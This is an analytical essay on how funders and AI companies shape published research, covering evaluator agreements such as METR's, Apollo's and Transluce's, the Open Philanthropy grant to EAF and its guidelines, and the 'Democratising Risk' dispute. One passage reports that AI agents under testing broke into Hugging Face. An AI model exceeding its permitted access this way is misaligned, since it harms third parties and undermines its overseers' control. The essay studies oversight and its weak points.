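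In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed in a note on independence that OpenAI had required the right to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later commented that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post not meant as formal oversight. At the top of its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again disclosed that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR (2026) used the same words for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

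OpenAI described its policy to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety. Evaluators who test a released model on their own may publish freely, but results from testing before release need OpenAI's prior approval. This requirement amounts to a veto, even if OpenAI has never refused approval. Under the same policy, OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

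METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had different terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI agreed from the start to let them describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information.

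To limit the harm from redactions, the researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had removed something. If they couldn't agree, a statement on the first page would warn that important information was missing. According to the published statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. One of those redactions concerned quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The private version quoted over 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

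OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such changes are harder for readers to allow for than a missing number, because the text doesn't show where they were made.

#### The evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports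 by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

Some terms are now public. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and Reuters reported the details in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has published terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

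| Arrangement | What the company can do to the text | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, model reports of 2025–26 | Review and approve the whole post | That OpenAI had this right |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | The terms, and whether important material is missing |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Approve publication | Not stated |
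| Anthropic's second and third tiers, with METR in the third | Require redactions | That it disputes a redaction |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How a redaction affects the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Keep results about internal-only models private | Not stated |

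Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a safety test was skipped, but no record of the decision existed and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal but probably not what the engineer said.

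The agreements with Apollo and METR are clearly better for readers than the 2025 approval clause, because a company that removes something now risks a public complaint. How much better they are depends on whether evaluators are willing to complain.

### Conditions on money and conditions on access

METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments, but it does take access and free use of models from the companies. Wijk and colleagues valued the credits they used in the Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR said in August 2026 it had raised over the previous six months. OpenAI therefore has little financial influence over METR, and someone who checked only METR's grants would not learn that OpenAI has the right to approve METR's posts.

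OpenAI has leverage over outside evaluators because it controls access to its unreleased models. An institute that loses one grant can look for another funder, but an evaluator that loses this access can't get it anywhere else. For access, the previous section's measure of conditionality is the chance that an evaluator is invited back if it complies, minus the chance if it declines. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

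A company can also shape a report by limiting what the evaluator sees, even if their agreement lets the evaluator publish everything it finds. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo, for its work at OpenAI, may speak freely only to employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

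Some evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with.

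Most research on existential risk doesn't require special access to AI models. A philosopher writing about s-risks can work from a library, so her funding agreement is the one to read. Someone studying whether AI models deceive their developers may have agreed to one set of terms with her funder and another with the organisation that gives her access to the models. A disclosure that covers only her funding would omit the access terms, which are the more restrictive set.

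### What a clean contract does not rule out

Even if the whole agreement, with every amendment, contains no limit on publication, the funder may still have influenced the text.

A company may have helped write the paper it funded. If one of its employees is a co-author, it can argue for changes at every stage and doesn't need a publication clause. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 260 of 388 published trials had at least one company employee among the authors, as did 14 of the 37 articles whose authors suggested that they were free to publish as they liked.

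A funder can also make requests that aren't in a written agreement. The study *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* identified sixty scientific events at which Coca-Cola had paid for speakers. In nine cases, company staff also wanted the speakers to discuss their results with journalists. A researcher could refuse without breaching any contract, but she might wonder whether Coca-Cola would fund her travel again.

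The wish to stay on good terms with companies can also affect a report, even when the agreement is fairly strong on paper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four AI companies let METR examine internal models and non-public evidence. They could decide which of that evidence METR might disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control. The report acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the project. METR let companies leave the pilot silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It also says it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, though an author can also have good reasons for doing so.

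Wijk and colleagues made a similar admission about the Hugging Face report. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and agreed redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and volunteering the problem counts in their favour. But no reader could have learned of it from the contract, and most authors in the same position would probably not have mentioned it.

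## Reconstructing an informal arrangement: the 2019 guidelines and a $1 million grant

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded $1 million to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). One of the two grant investigators, Nick Beckstead, had been working with EAF on guidelines for writing about the long-term future. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher to whom EAF sent the guidelines, thinks the grant may have depended on them. Nobody has published the grant agreement, and it might not mention such an arrangement anyway. Outsiders have to work from the guidelines, some dated messages, the grant page and a few sentences in annual reviews.

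EAF was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. EAF's researchers studied s-risks under the name Foundational Research Institute (FRI). In 2020 EAF and FRI brought this work together as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | EAF writes the first version of its guidelines |
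| May | EAF holds a research retreat, and Beckstead invites some of the guests |
| 3 July | Beckstead last updates a second set of guidelines, which he wrote himself |
| July, day unknown | Open Philanthropy awards the grant |
| 18 July | Stefan Torges, a co-executive director of EAF, sends both documents to Knutsson |
| 26 July | Torges asks whether Knutsson has considered changing the title or abstract of a paper |
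| 29 July | Knutsson proposes that FRI remove him from its website |
| 10 September | EAF updates its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his criticism |
| 31 October to 8 November | Knutsson questions both organisations and gets no substantive answers |
| About December | EAF makes the guidelines public |

Most of the details from 18 July onwards come from Knutsson, who quotes several of the messages.

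EAF's first draft came about four months before the award, so the award can't have prompted it, but a conversation about a possible grant could have. If Open Philanthropy's investigations took one to three months in 2019, as they typically do now, this one probably overlapped with the drafting. The most useful missing date is when Open Philanthropy first discussed a grant with EAF.

Open Philanthropy's public page about the grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* (2019), names Beckstead and Claire Zabel as the investigators. Open Philanthropy wrote that EAF's speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise", and that it had therefore felt ambivalent about EAF until then. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between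 different value systems".

That comes close to describing the aim of the guidelines, but the page doesn't mention them, even though an investigator and EAF staff reviewed the text before publication. Good Ventures posted a shorter description that leaves out the remarks about ambivalence and careful communication, which are the best public clue to what the funder wanted.

The grant was large for EAF. CLR's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) gives a budget of $994,000 for the following year, and half of the two-year grant would have covered about 50% of it. (Some of the money was for EAF's own grantmaking, so the true share was probably lower.)

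### What EAF asked writers to do

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, start from a worry about violence. They describe three beliefs that they consider dangerous in combination:

- The future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- One should always maximise expected value as one sees it, even against common-sense morality and the views of most other people.
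- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who held all three beliefs might decide to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. Removing any one of the beliefs would break the combination. EAF said it already discouraged the second, and it regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so it also asked for less advocacy of the first, the "negative future" claim. Only that belief is mainly a claim about what the world will be like and how to value it, so the choice put much of the burden on people who study that question.

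The request covered personal blogs, social media, books, talks and scholarly publications. EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It encouraged authors to reconsider publishing a text if its core presented efforts to increase extinction risk as praiseworthy, made destroying the world a salient option, or suggested methods. Authors could instead share such work privately among researchers. EAF also suggested that they consider asking Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the guidelines, for feedback before publication.

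Authors determined to discuss the more fundamental questions were supposed to present the other side more fully than academic norms require. EAF suggested seven texts for questions about values. Five have an author who wrote or endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Beckstead himself, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Knutsson objects to this, and asked whether any of these people had expressed a wish about the list. EAF could have chosen the same names unprompted, because they were prominent writers on the subject in a small community. It also told authors to judge for themselves which sources were appropriate.

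Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they were not asking anyone to lie or distort their views, and that an author who couldn't reconcile cooperation with honesty should choose honesty. This instruction protects an author from having to write something she believes is false, but it gives much less protection to a claim she could leave out. The researcher in the earlier example, who cut a section arguing that some futures would be worse than extinction, could have followed the advice about content without breaking the instruction about honesty.

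Most of the wording in the guidelines is mild, with many uses of "consider" and "encourage". But Knutsson understood from Torges that they were binding on anyone EAF or FRI employed or funded. If he was right, the guidelines could have affected people outside the organisation, since EAF made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019. An employment contract or the letter for one of those grants would show whether following the guidelines was a formal condition.

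All these quotations come from the version of 10 September. Knutsson can no longer open the July version that Torges first showed him, and EAF declined to share it. He thinks EAF may have softened some of the language after he complained. The September text may therefore be milder than the one that existed when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

### What Beckstead asked in return

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asks writers who mainly want to prevent extinction to acknowledge that the future could contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives, and to avoid suggesting that longtermism is only about extinction. He also asks them to point out any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it would be very good for many flourishing generations to exist.

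He asks writers to highlight, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical harms, and puts this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He recommends this only if the author is comfortable doing it and finds it plausibly helpful, the audience is likely to be receptive, and the author follows EAF's guidelines. He also says that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism should consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for comments.

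Beckstead, like EAF, tells authors to put the truth first when they can't resolve a conflict. He is more specific about what would be counterproductive, such as an author citing work that doesn't merit it or treating an idea as more plausible than she thinks it is.

Beckstead mostly asks authors to add something, whereas EAF sometimes asks them to leave something out. He does not ask anyone to write less about the idea that a long future would be astronomically valuable, which would be the natural counterpart of EAF's request about the "negative future" claim. The exchange could still have been very good for someone who only wants more work on preventing s-risks, because influential authors would take the subject more seriously, but it looks like a loss for someone who thinks the pessimistic argument is true and important.

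Knutsson asked both organisations whether Beckstead was involved in writing EAF's text, and the documents also partly answer that question. EAF credits him in a footnote with a set of examples that clarify which violent acts its rules cover. The same examples appear in his own guidelines, and the two documents share a long passage against violence almost word for word. The examples include a bank robbery and a break-in at a factory farm, so they don't show that Beckstead wrote or requested anything about the "negative future" claim. Knutsson says he gathered from a conversation that Beckstead was involved in that part too.

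He also asked whether any such work was part of Beckstead's job. Open Philanthropy was clearly involved as an organisation in Beckstead's own guidelines. It endorsed them, and anyone who wanted to share the document had to write to an Open Philanthropy address for permission. People who knew of someone advocating violence could report it to Zabel, the grant's other investigator, at her work address. None of this establishes what either investigator told EAF about money.

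### Knutsson's case

In 2019 Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University. He had been a researcher at FRI, which still listed him on its website. He had seen the organisation from the inside but no longer depended on it for his salary.

Knutsson hedges his central claim twice. He writes that he *gathers*, from a conversation with a manager at EAF, that the grant *might* not have been made if EAF had not written its guidelines. He doesn't name or quote the manager, who could have been reporting something Open Philanthropy had said or could have been guessing. Saying that EAF admitted the grant was conditional would go well beyond what Knutsson claims.

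Knutsson also says he was essentially told that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines, though he doesn't say who told him. That would be an implicit condition on a researcher, whatever Open Philanthropy did or didn't tell EAF, and Knutsson would be reporting it first-hand.

#### The attempt to change a paper

The only identified attempt to change a forthcoming paper concerned Knutsson's "The World Destruction Argument". Negative utilitarianism is roughly the view that reducing suffering is all that matters morally, and critics object that it would favour destroying the world. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it could favour killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings.

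On 26 July, after a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or the abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson said no, and added that he doubted he could change the paper anyway, since the publisher was already copy-editing and typesetting it. Torges did not pursue the matter. Knutsson was using the same title in October, so it apparently did not change. Comparing the accepted manuscript with the journal's version would show whether the abstract changed.

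This was an informal request from a manager at a grantee, and it apparently changed nothing. Knutsson doesn't object to people suggesting improvements at a late stage, and says somebody else did so without bothering him. But this request troubled him because Torges's organisation had just made an agreement with an investigator of its large grant, and Knutsson thinks the investigator would have liked the paper changed or not published at all.

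However, EAF had its own reason to ask. The passage in its guidelines about texts that make world destruction a salient option appears to link to this paper. The request also fits a worry about violence quite well, since a new title and abstract might stop an unstable reader from picking up the phrase but would leave the argument intact for philosophers. It would have been a weak way to suppress the argument, although a duller title might have meant fewer readers.

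In another message that day, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson didn't feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his academic position. Knutsson presumes "Nick" was Beckstead. If so, Torges thought Beckstead would be interested in whether Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, had endorsed them, which makes it a little more likely that Beckstead cared how widely researchers accepted them. The message doesn't show that Beckstead knew of the question about the title.

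#### Other approaches to authors

Knutsson describes two further cases. In the first, he told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar, "Pessimism about the Future", whose abstract argued that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson accepts that a warning about extremists would have been fine, but he doesn't know what Torges said, which the professor could clarify by email.

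In September, someone quoted Knutsson's paper in a question on an effective altruism forum about thought experiments in which one population replaces another. According to Knutsson, Vollmer wrote to him that he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post appeared, so this is evidence of what Vollmer was prepared to do, not of actual suppression.

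#### The questions that went unanswered

*E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (Knutsson, 2019) reproduces Knutsson's questions to the funder. Besides asking about conditions, he asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether the organisation had tried to influence what other grantees wrote about ethics. A communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond the grant page.

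Knutsson sent similar questions to Torges. *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019) reports that Torges first said he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarises the replies from both organisations instead of quoting them, because neither had told him whether he could share them. In January 2020 he wrote to Beckstead on social media and had seen no reply by the end of the month.

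#### How far to rely on him

His account is stronger because he gives dates, quotes messages that could embarrass him if he had altered them, and separates what he saw from what he inferred. He also writes that he doesn't mean to ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI.

There are also reasons to treat Knutsson's account with some caution. He was a party to the dispute, since Torges had asked about his paper. He had started writing a critical essay about the same circles in 2017, so he probably read the 2019 messages with some suspicion. He didn't ask the people he criticised for comment before he published, partly because he feared for his safety. Elsewhere in the same essay, he wrote that a private message meant one thing, then conceded after the sender objected that it could reasonably mean another. That mistake matters because the central claim also rests on his reading of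 something said to him in private.

### EAF's case

EAF mainly argues that the guidelines reduce the risk of violence. Vollmer and colleagues admitted they knew of no specific case of wrongful aggression, so the guidelines were a precaution. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, could plausibly lead to more suffering, and would damage the reputation of everyone who works on s-risks. On this view, someone who believes the future will be bad still has good reason to be careful about saying so.

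Knutsson doubts that fear of violence is the whole explanation. Beckstead and several of the endorsers have promoted forms of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and critics have long objected that it can justify killing. Knutsson suspects they are especially worried about killing that would prevent a vast future, and want their own view of that future to prevail. This is speculation about motives, and Beckstead's guidelines count against it to some extent, because he warns his own side about naive consequentialism and recommends references on moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone. Whatever the motives, Knutsson is right that Beckstead asks for warnings alongside consequentialist arguments, whereas EAF would sometimes have preferred that an author not make the pessimistic argument in public at all.

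EAF also says that it got a lot in return. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response to theirs. Torges described a "coordinated effort" when he sent the documents to Knutsson, and conceded that EAF would do less to promote pessimism about the future. But he expected a better discussion overall, because more widely read authors would take s-risks into account. EAF had already been able to comment on material from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

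If EAF's account of the order of events is right, Beckstead didn't simply give his grantee a list of demands. But the account leaves open who first suggested that EAF write guidelines. A funder can also respond to a grantee's offer with its own concession and still treat the offer as a reason to give money.

EAF told recipients of the guidelines that money was one of the expected benefits. Vollmer and colleagues list "increased access to large donors" among the gains from cooperation, next to joint retreats with leading AI researchers. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and added in brackets "including the Open Philanthropy Project's grant". The sentence isn't perfectly clear, but the most natural reading is that EAF saw the grant as partly a result of the guidelines, or of the cooperation behind them. EAF may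 also have meant the grant only as an example of the kind of interest it hoped for. In neither case did EAF say that the grant had been conditional.

This sentence is arguably the best piece of evidence in the case, since EAF received the money and volunteered the statement. But EAF had a reason to exaggerate, because some of its supporters disliked the guidelines and a large grant was a good way to show what the guidelines had achieved.

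Until Knutsson published his criticism in October 2019, readers of a paper by an EAF-funded author, unlike recipients of the guidelines, had no obvious way of knowing that EAF had asked its authors to say less about one conclusion. EAF itself didn't publish the guidelines until about December. In the same plans, it acknowledged that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It had first planned to wait for Beckstead's endorsers to decide whether to publish his guidelines.

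### What happened after the grant

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then its s-risk work had moved to CLR, and CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* postponed the evaluation by a few months. A year later, CLR (2021) reported that it had talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and then decided to extend its "commitment" to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It said it hadn't been able to put as much effort into the review as it wanted, and planned a more thorough one for 2022.

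"Commitment" is a strong word for advice that authors were free to ignore, and it suggests that CLR felt it owed somebody something. It would also be odd for CLR to consult a funder about rules for its own writing if the funder had no stake in them. But Open Philanthropy was the other party to a reciprocal arrangement, so CLR had a reason to consult it regardless of money.

The two-year grant would have run out around the middle of 2021. By then CLR had other support, including about $1,240,000 in grants from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit that CLR staff advised. If CLR had adopted the guidelines only to get the 2019 grant, it could have let them lapse. It may have kept them because it believed in them, or because it hoped for more funding from Open Philanthropy. CLR could say whether it renewed, revised or dropped them after 2022.

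### Three explanations

There are three main ways in which the guidelines and the grant could be connected:

- **Required.** Open Philanthropy would not have made the grant without the guidelines.
- **Helpful.** The guidelines made the grant likelier or larger, but EAF could have received one without them.
- **Unrelated.** Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant either way.

The first two explanations both involve an implicit condition but differ in how strong it was. None of the three implies that EAF was insincere, because its managers could have fully agreed with the guidelines and still needed them to get the grant.

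The guidelines and the grant could be unrelated in this sense and still have a common cause. According to the 2020 plans, EAF had tried for four years to get closer to the people who work on extinction, and had decided after feedback from them to do less public moral advocacy. Open Philanthropy may have noticed this change and funded EAF because of it. The guidelines would then also have come from that change, and the funder's influence would be closer to selection.

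The table gives illustrative likelihood ratios for each piece of evidence, measured against "unrelated", which is fixed at 1.

| Evidence | Required | Helpful | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's stated concern about careful communication and shared objectives | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Beckstead worked on the guidelines and investigated the grant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| EAF had its own reasons for the guidelines and was already changing course | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
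| EAF linked the guidelines to funders' interest, including the grant | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Knutsson's report of his conversation with a manager | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither organisation answered his questions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| CLR talked to Open Philanthropy before extending its commitment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All of them multiplied | 18 | 36 | 1 |

Some of these numbers need defending. EAF's own reasons for writing the guidelines count against "required" because an organisation that already wants to write guidelines doesn't need a condition to make it write them. The sentence about funders favours "helpful" over "required" because an organisation that had accepted a strict condition would probably have been less eager to advertise the connection. Knutsson's report favours "required", but only slightly, because even if the guidelines had merely raised the odds of the grant, it would still be true that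 the grant "might" not have been made without them.

Suppose a reader starts by giving "required" a 20% chance and each of the others 40%, or odds of 1 : 2 : 2. Multiplying these by 18 : 36 : 1 gives 18 : 72 : 2, or about 20%, 78% and 2%.

That calculation treats the rows as independent, but they aren't. The sentence about funders and the remark to Knutsson both come from managers at EAF, who could have shared a mistaken belief about why they got the grant. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose and Beckstead's work on the guidelines both reflect the funder's interest in how EAF communicated. A more careful reader might leave out Beckstead's role and the unanswered questions, and reduce the ratios for Knutsson's report from 4 : 2 : 1 to 2 : 1 : 1. The combined ratios would then be 4 : 8 : 1.

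| How the reader treats the evidence | Required | Helpful | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows as independent | 20% | 78% | 2% |
| Overlapping evidence discounted | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| The same, but EAF's sentence about funders counts for nothing and Knutsson's report gets its full weight | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| The same, but neither of those counts for anything | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Overlap discounted, starting from 50%, 25% and 25% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
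| Overlap discounted, starting from 5%, 15% and 80% | 9% | 55% | 36% |

"Helpful" is the most likely explanation, or tied for most likely, in every row. This is partly because it is the vaguest, covering everything from a slight preference to a grant that would have been very unlikely without the guidelines. The chance of "unrelated" varies from 2% to 36%, depending mostly on how much weight a reader gives to two remarks by managers at EAF and on the probability the reader started with.

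The evidence barely distinguishes "required" from "helpful". In the second row, it moves the odds of "required" to "helpful" from 1 : 2 to 1 : 4, and a reader who judged Knutsson's report to be twice as favourable to "required" would be back at 1 : 2. Anyone confident that Open Philanthropy did or didn't impose a condition must be relying heavily on their prior opinion of the people involved.

### Records that would decide it

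A single document could outweigh everything in the table. If an email turned up in which an investigator told EAF that there would be no grant without guidelines, and a reader thought it 50 times as likely under "required" as under either of the others, the 18% in the second row would rise to 92%. These are the records most worth asking for:

- **Open Philanthropy's internal case for the grant.** If the process resembled today's, an investigator wrote down the reasons for the grant before senior staff approved it. A draft that listed the guidelines as an achievement would support "helpful", while one that made the grant depend on them would support "required". A full case that never mentioned them would be good evidence for "unrelated".
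- **Messages between the investigators and EAF from late 2018 to July 2019.** These should show when talk of a grant began, who first proposed guidelines, and whether anyone discussed the two together. Notes of calls would matter as much as emails.
- **The March and July versions of EAF's guidelines, with comments and edit history.** EAF wrote at least the September version as a Google document, and an edit history might show what Beckstead added, particularly to the passages on the "negative future" claim and on which texts to cite.
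- **The grant agreement.** A clause about the guidelines would settle the matter. Its absence would change little, because nobody has alleged that the condition was in writing.
- **EAF's employment contracts and grant letters from 2019.** These would test Knutsson's understanding that EAF's staff and grantees had to follow the guidelines, which is a separate question from what Open Philanthropy required.

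There is also a test that needs no private documents. In his message about endorsements, Torges compared Knutsson's reluctance to the reservations of "GPI", presumably the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. EAF says Beckstead wrote his guidelines for GPI and other organisations, but GPI is not among the endorsers. If Open Philanthropy went on funding GPI as generously as before, that would be some evidence that a grantee could decline to sign without losing money. It would be weak evidence about EAF, because GPI did different work and the ambivalence Open Philanthropy expressed on its grant page for EAF was not about GPI. A better comparison would be another suffering-focused group that applied to Open Philanthropy at about the same time and refused to adopt any guidelines, if one exists.

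## Weighing reports of pressure and self-censorship

When a grant investigator objects to a paper by phone, the best evidence afterwards may be what someone says about the call. The same is true when a colleague advises against publishing, or when an author quietly drops a chapter. Knutsson's report of a remark by a manager at EAF is one piece of testimony like this, and other researchers have made broader claims about fear of funders. Five questions help in judging any of them:

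- Who is speaking? An author can describe what a colleague told her, but knows much less about what the colleague told other people. An anonymous author may be just as honest, but readers can't check whether she was in a position to know, or whether two anonymous reports come from the same person.
- Did the person who applied the pressure speak for the funder? A grant investigator may well have, at least about her own grants. The director of an institute did not, however well she knows the funder's staff.
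- What did the witness see or hear? She may accurately report that a colleague said a paper would cost the institute its grant, without knowing whether the colleague was right.
- What does the witness stand to gain or lose? An accusation can draw attention to a neglected paper, but it can also cost a researcher her next job. A denial protects a funder's reputation.
- Do records exist? Emails and comments on a draft are more reliable than memory. A witness may have a good reason for not publishing them, such as protecting a colleague, but could still show them to someone both sides trust.

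### The warnings about "Democratising Risk"

The best-known case concerns two insiders' critique of their own field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existential risk research depends too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. The first is that it would be good for humans to become, or give way to, technologically enhanced beings. The second is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. The third is strong longtermism, on which the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. They say that few people hold all three beliefs, and that the combination distorts the field's definitions. For example, under one influential definition, both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress are existential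 catastrophes. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of what the future should contain, and to give the public more say in policy.

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also called *Democratising Risk* (2021), which is mostly about how colleagues reacted to drafts. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and she praised many of them. But she wrote that others had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders who shared the techno-utopian approach. She said these people, often senior scholars, told her and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.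 Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was warranted.

She says that some reviewers tried to stop the paper, and that their main reason was fear of funders. She does not say whether any funder would have punished the authors.

The first claim is vague, because "tried to prevent" could mean anything from firm advice to a threat about someone's job. In a later comment, Cremer said some of the people concerned had influence over funding and research posts for junior researchers. Even sincere advice from someone with that influence is hard to ignore.

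The second claim is about motive, which is harder to establish. The same remark about funders could have come from a reviewer who wanted to protect an institute's grant, one who thought the paper was bad and found it kinder to mention funders than to say so, or one who liked the paper and worried about the authors' careers.

Several other people commented under the post, and they differ a lot in what they could have known:

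| Witness | What they could know first-hand | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp | What reviewers told them | They wanted the paper and their proposed reforms to get a hearing |
| The senior scholars | Why they gave the warning, and whether anyone at a funder had prompted it | Cremer has protected their identities, so nobody can question them |
| Lukas, a commenter | What Cremer told him in a private call | He depended largely on her account |
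| Joey, a commenter | Similar warnings that he had heard from several sources | He gave no names, dates or papers |
| Ben, who had advised Cremer at FHI | Her character and motives | He had no first-hand knowledge of the reviewers' discussions |

Lukas is the most useful supporting witness because he began as a sceptic. He found it hard to believe that anyone had given such a warning, and wrote that only a cartoon villain would say it. After the call, he accepted that some people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication because of funding. He also thought the case depended on a particular combination of circumstances, and that not every part of the movement was under the same pressure.

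Ben was responding to a different doubt, from someone who had suggested that the post was a bid for sympathy, perhaps even for money. He wrote that he was very confident Cremer's frustration was genuine, and the doubter then withdrew most of the suspicion. This makes it less likely that she invented or exaggerated the story, but it can't show that she understood the reviewers' motives correctly.

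At least one senior researcher therefore probably warned the authors about funders. It is much less clear how many did so and how hard they pushed. The reviewers' emails and written comments on the drafts would help answer both questions.

### What the funders said

Funders and people close to them replied quickly. William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, wrote that he was sorry about the authors' experience. He offered to fund or otherwise help with in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. The head of EA Funds also expressed interest in paying for critiques. A grantmaker whom other commenters call Nick said he wouldn't count such criticism as a "black mark" in any funding decision he made. Another commenter agreed and added that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

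These replies are good evidence that the warnings were not official policy, but weaker evidence about how the authors' next application would have fared, because a funder that did hold grudges would probably have said much the same. Suppose 90% of tolerant funders would make such a statement, and 60% of vindictive ones. The likelihood ratio for "vindictive" is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, so a reader who initially put the chance that a funder was vindictive at 20% would lower it to 14%. A public promise can still change a funder's behaviour, because it makes a later breach more embarrassing. MacAskill's offer would become much stronger evidence if someone listed the critics who took it up and what they received.

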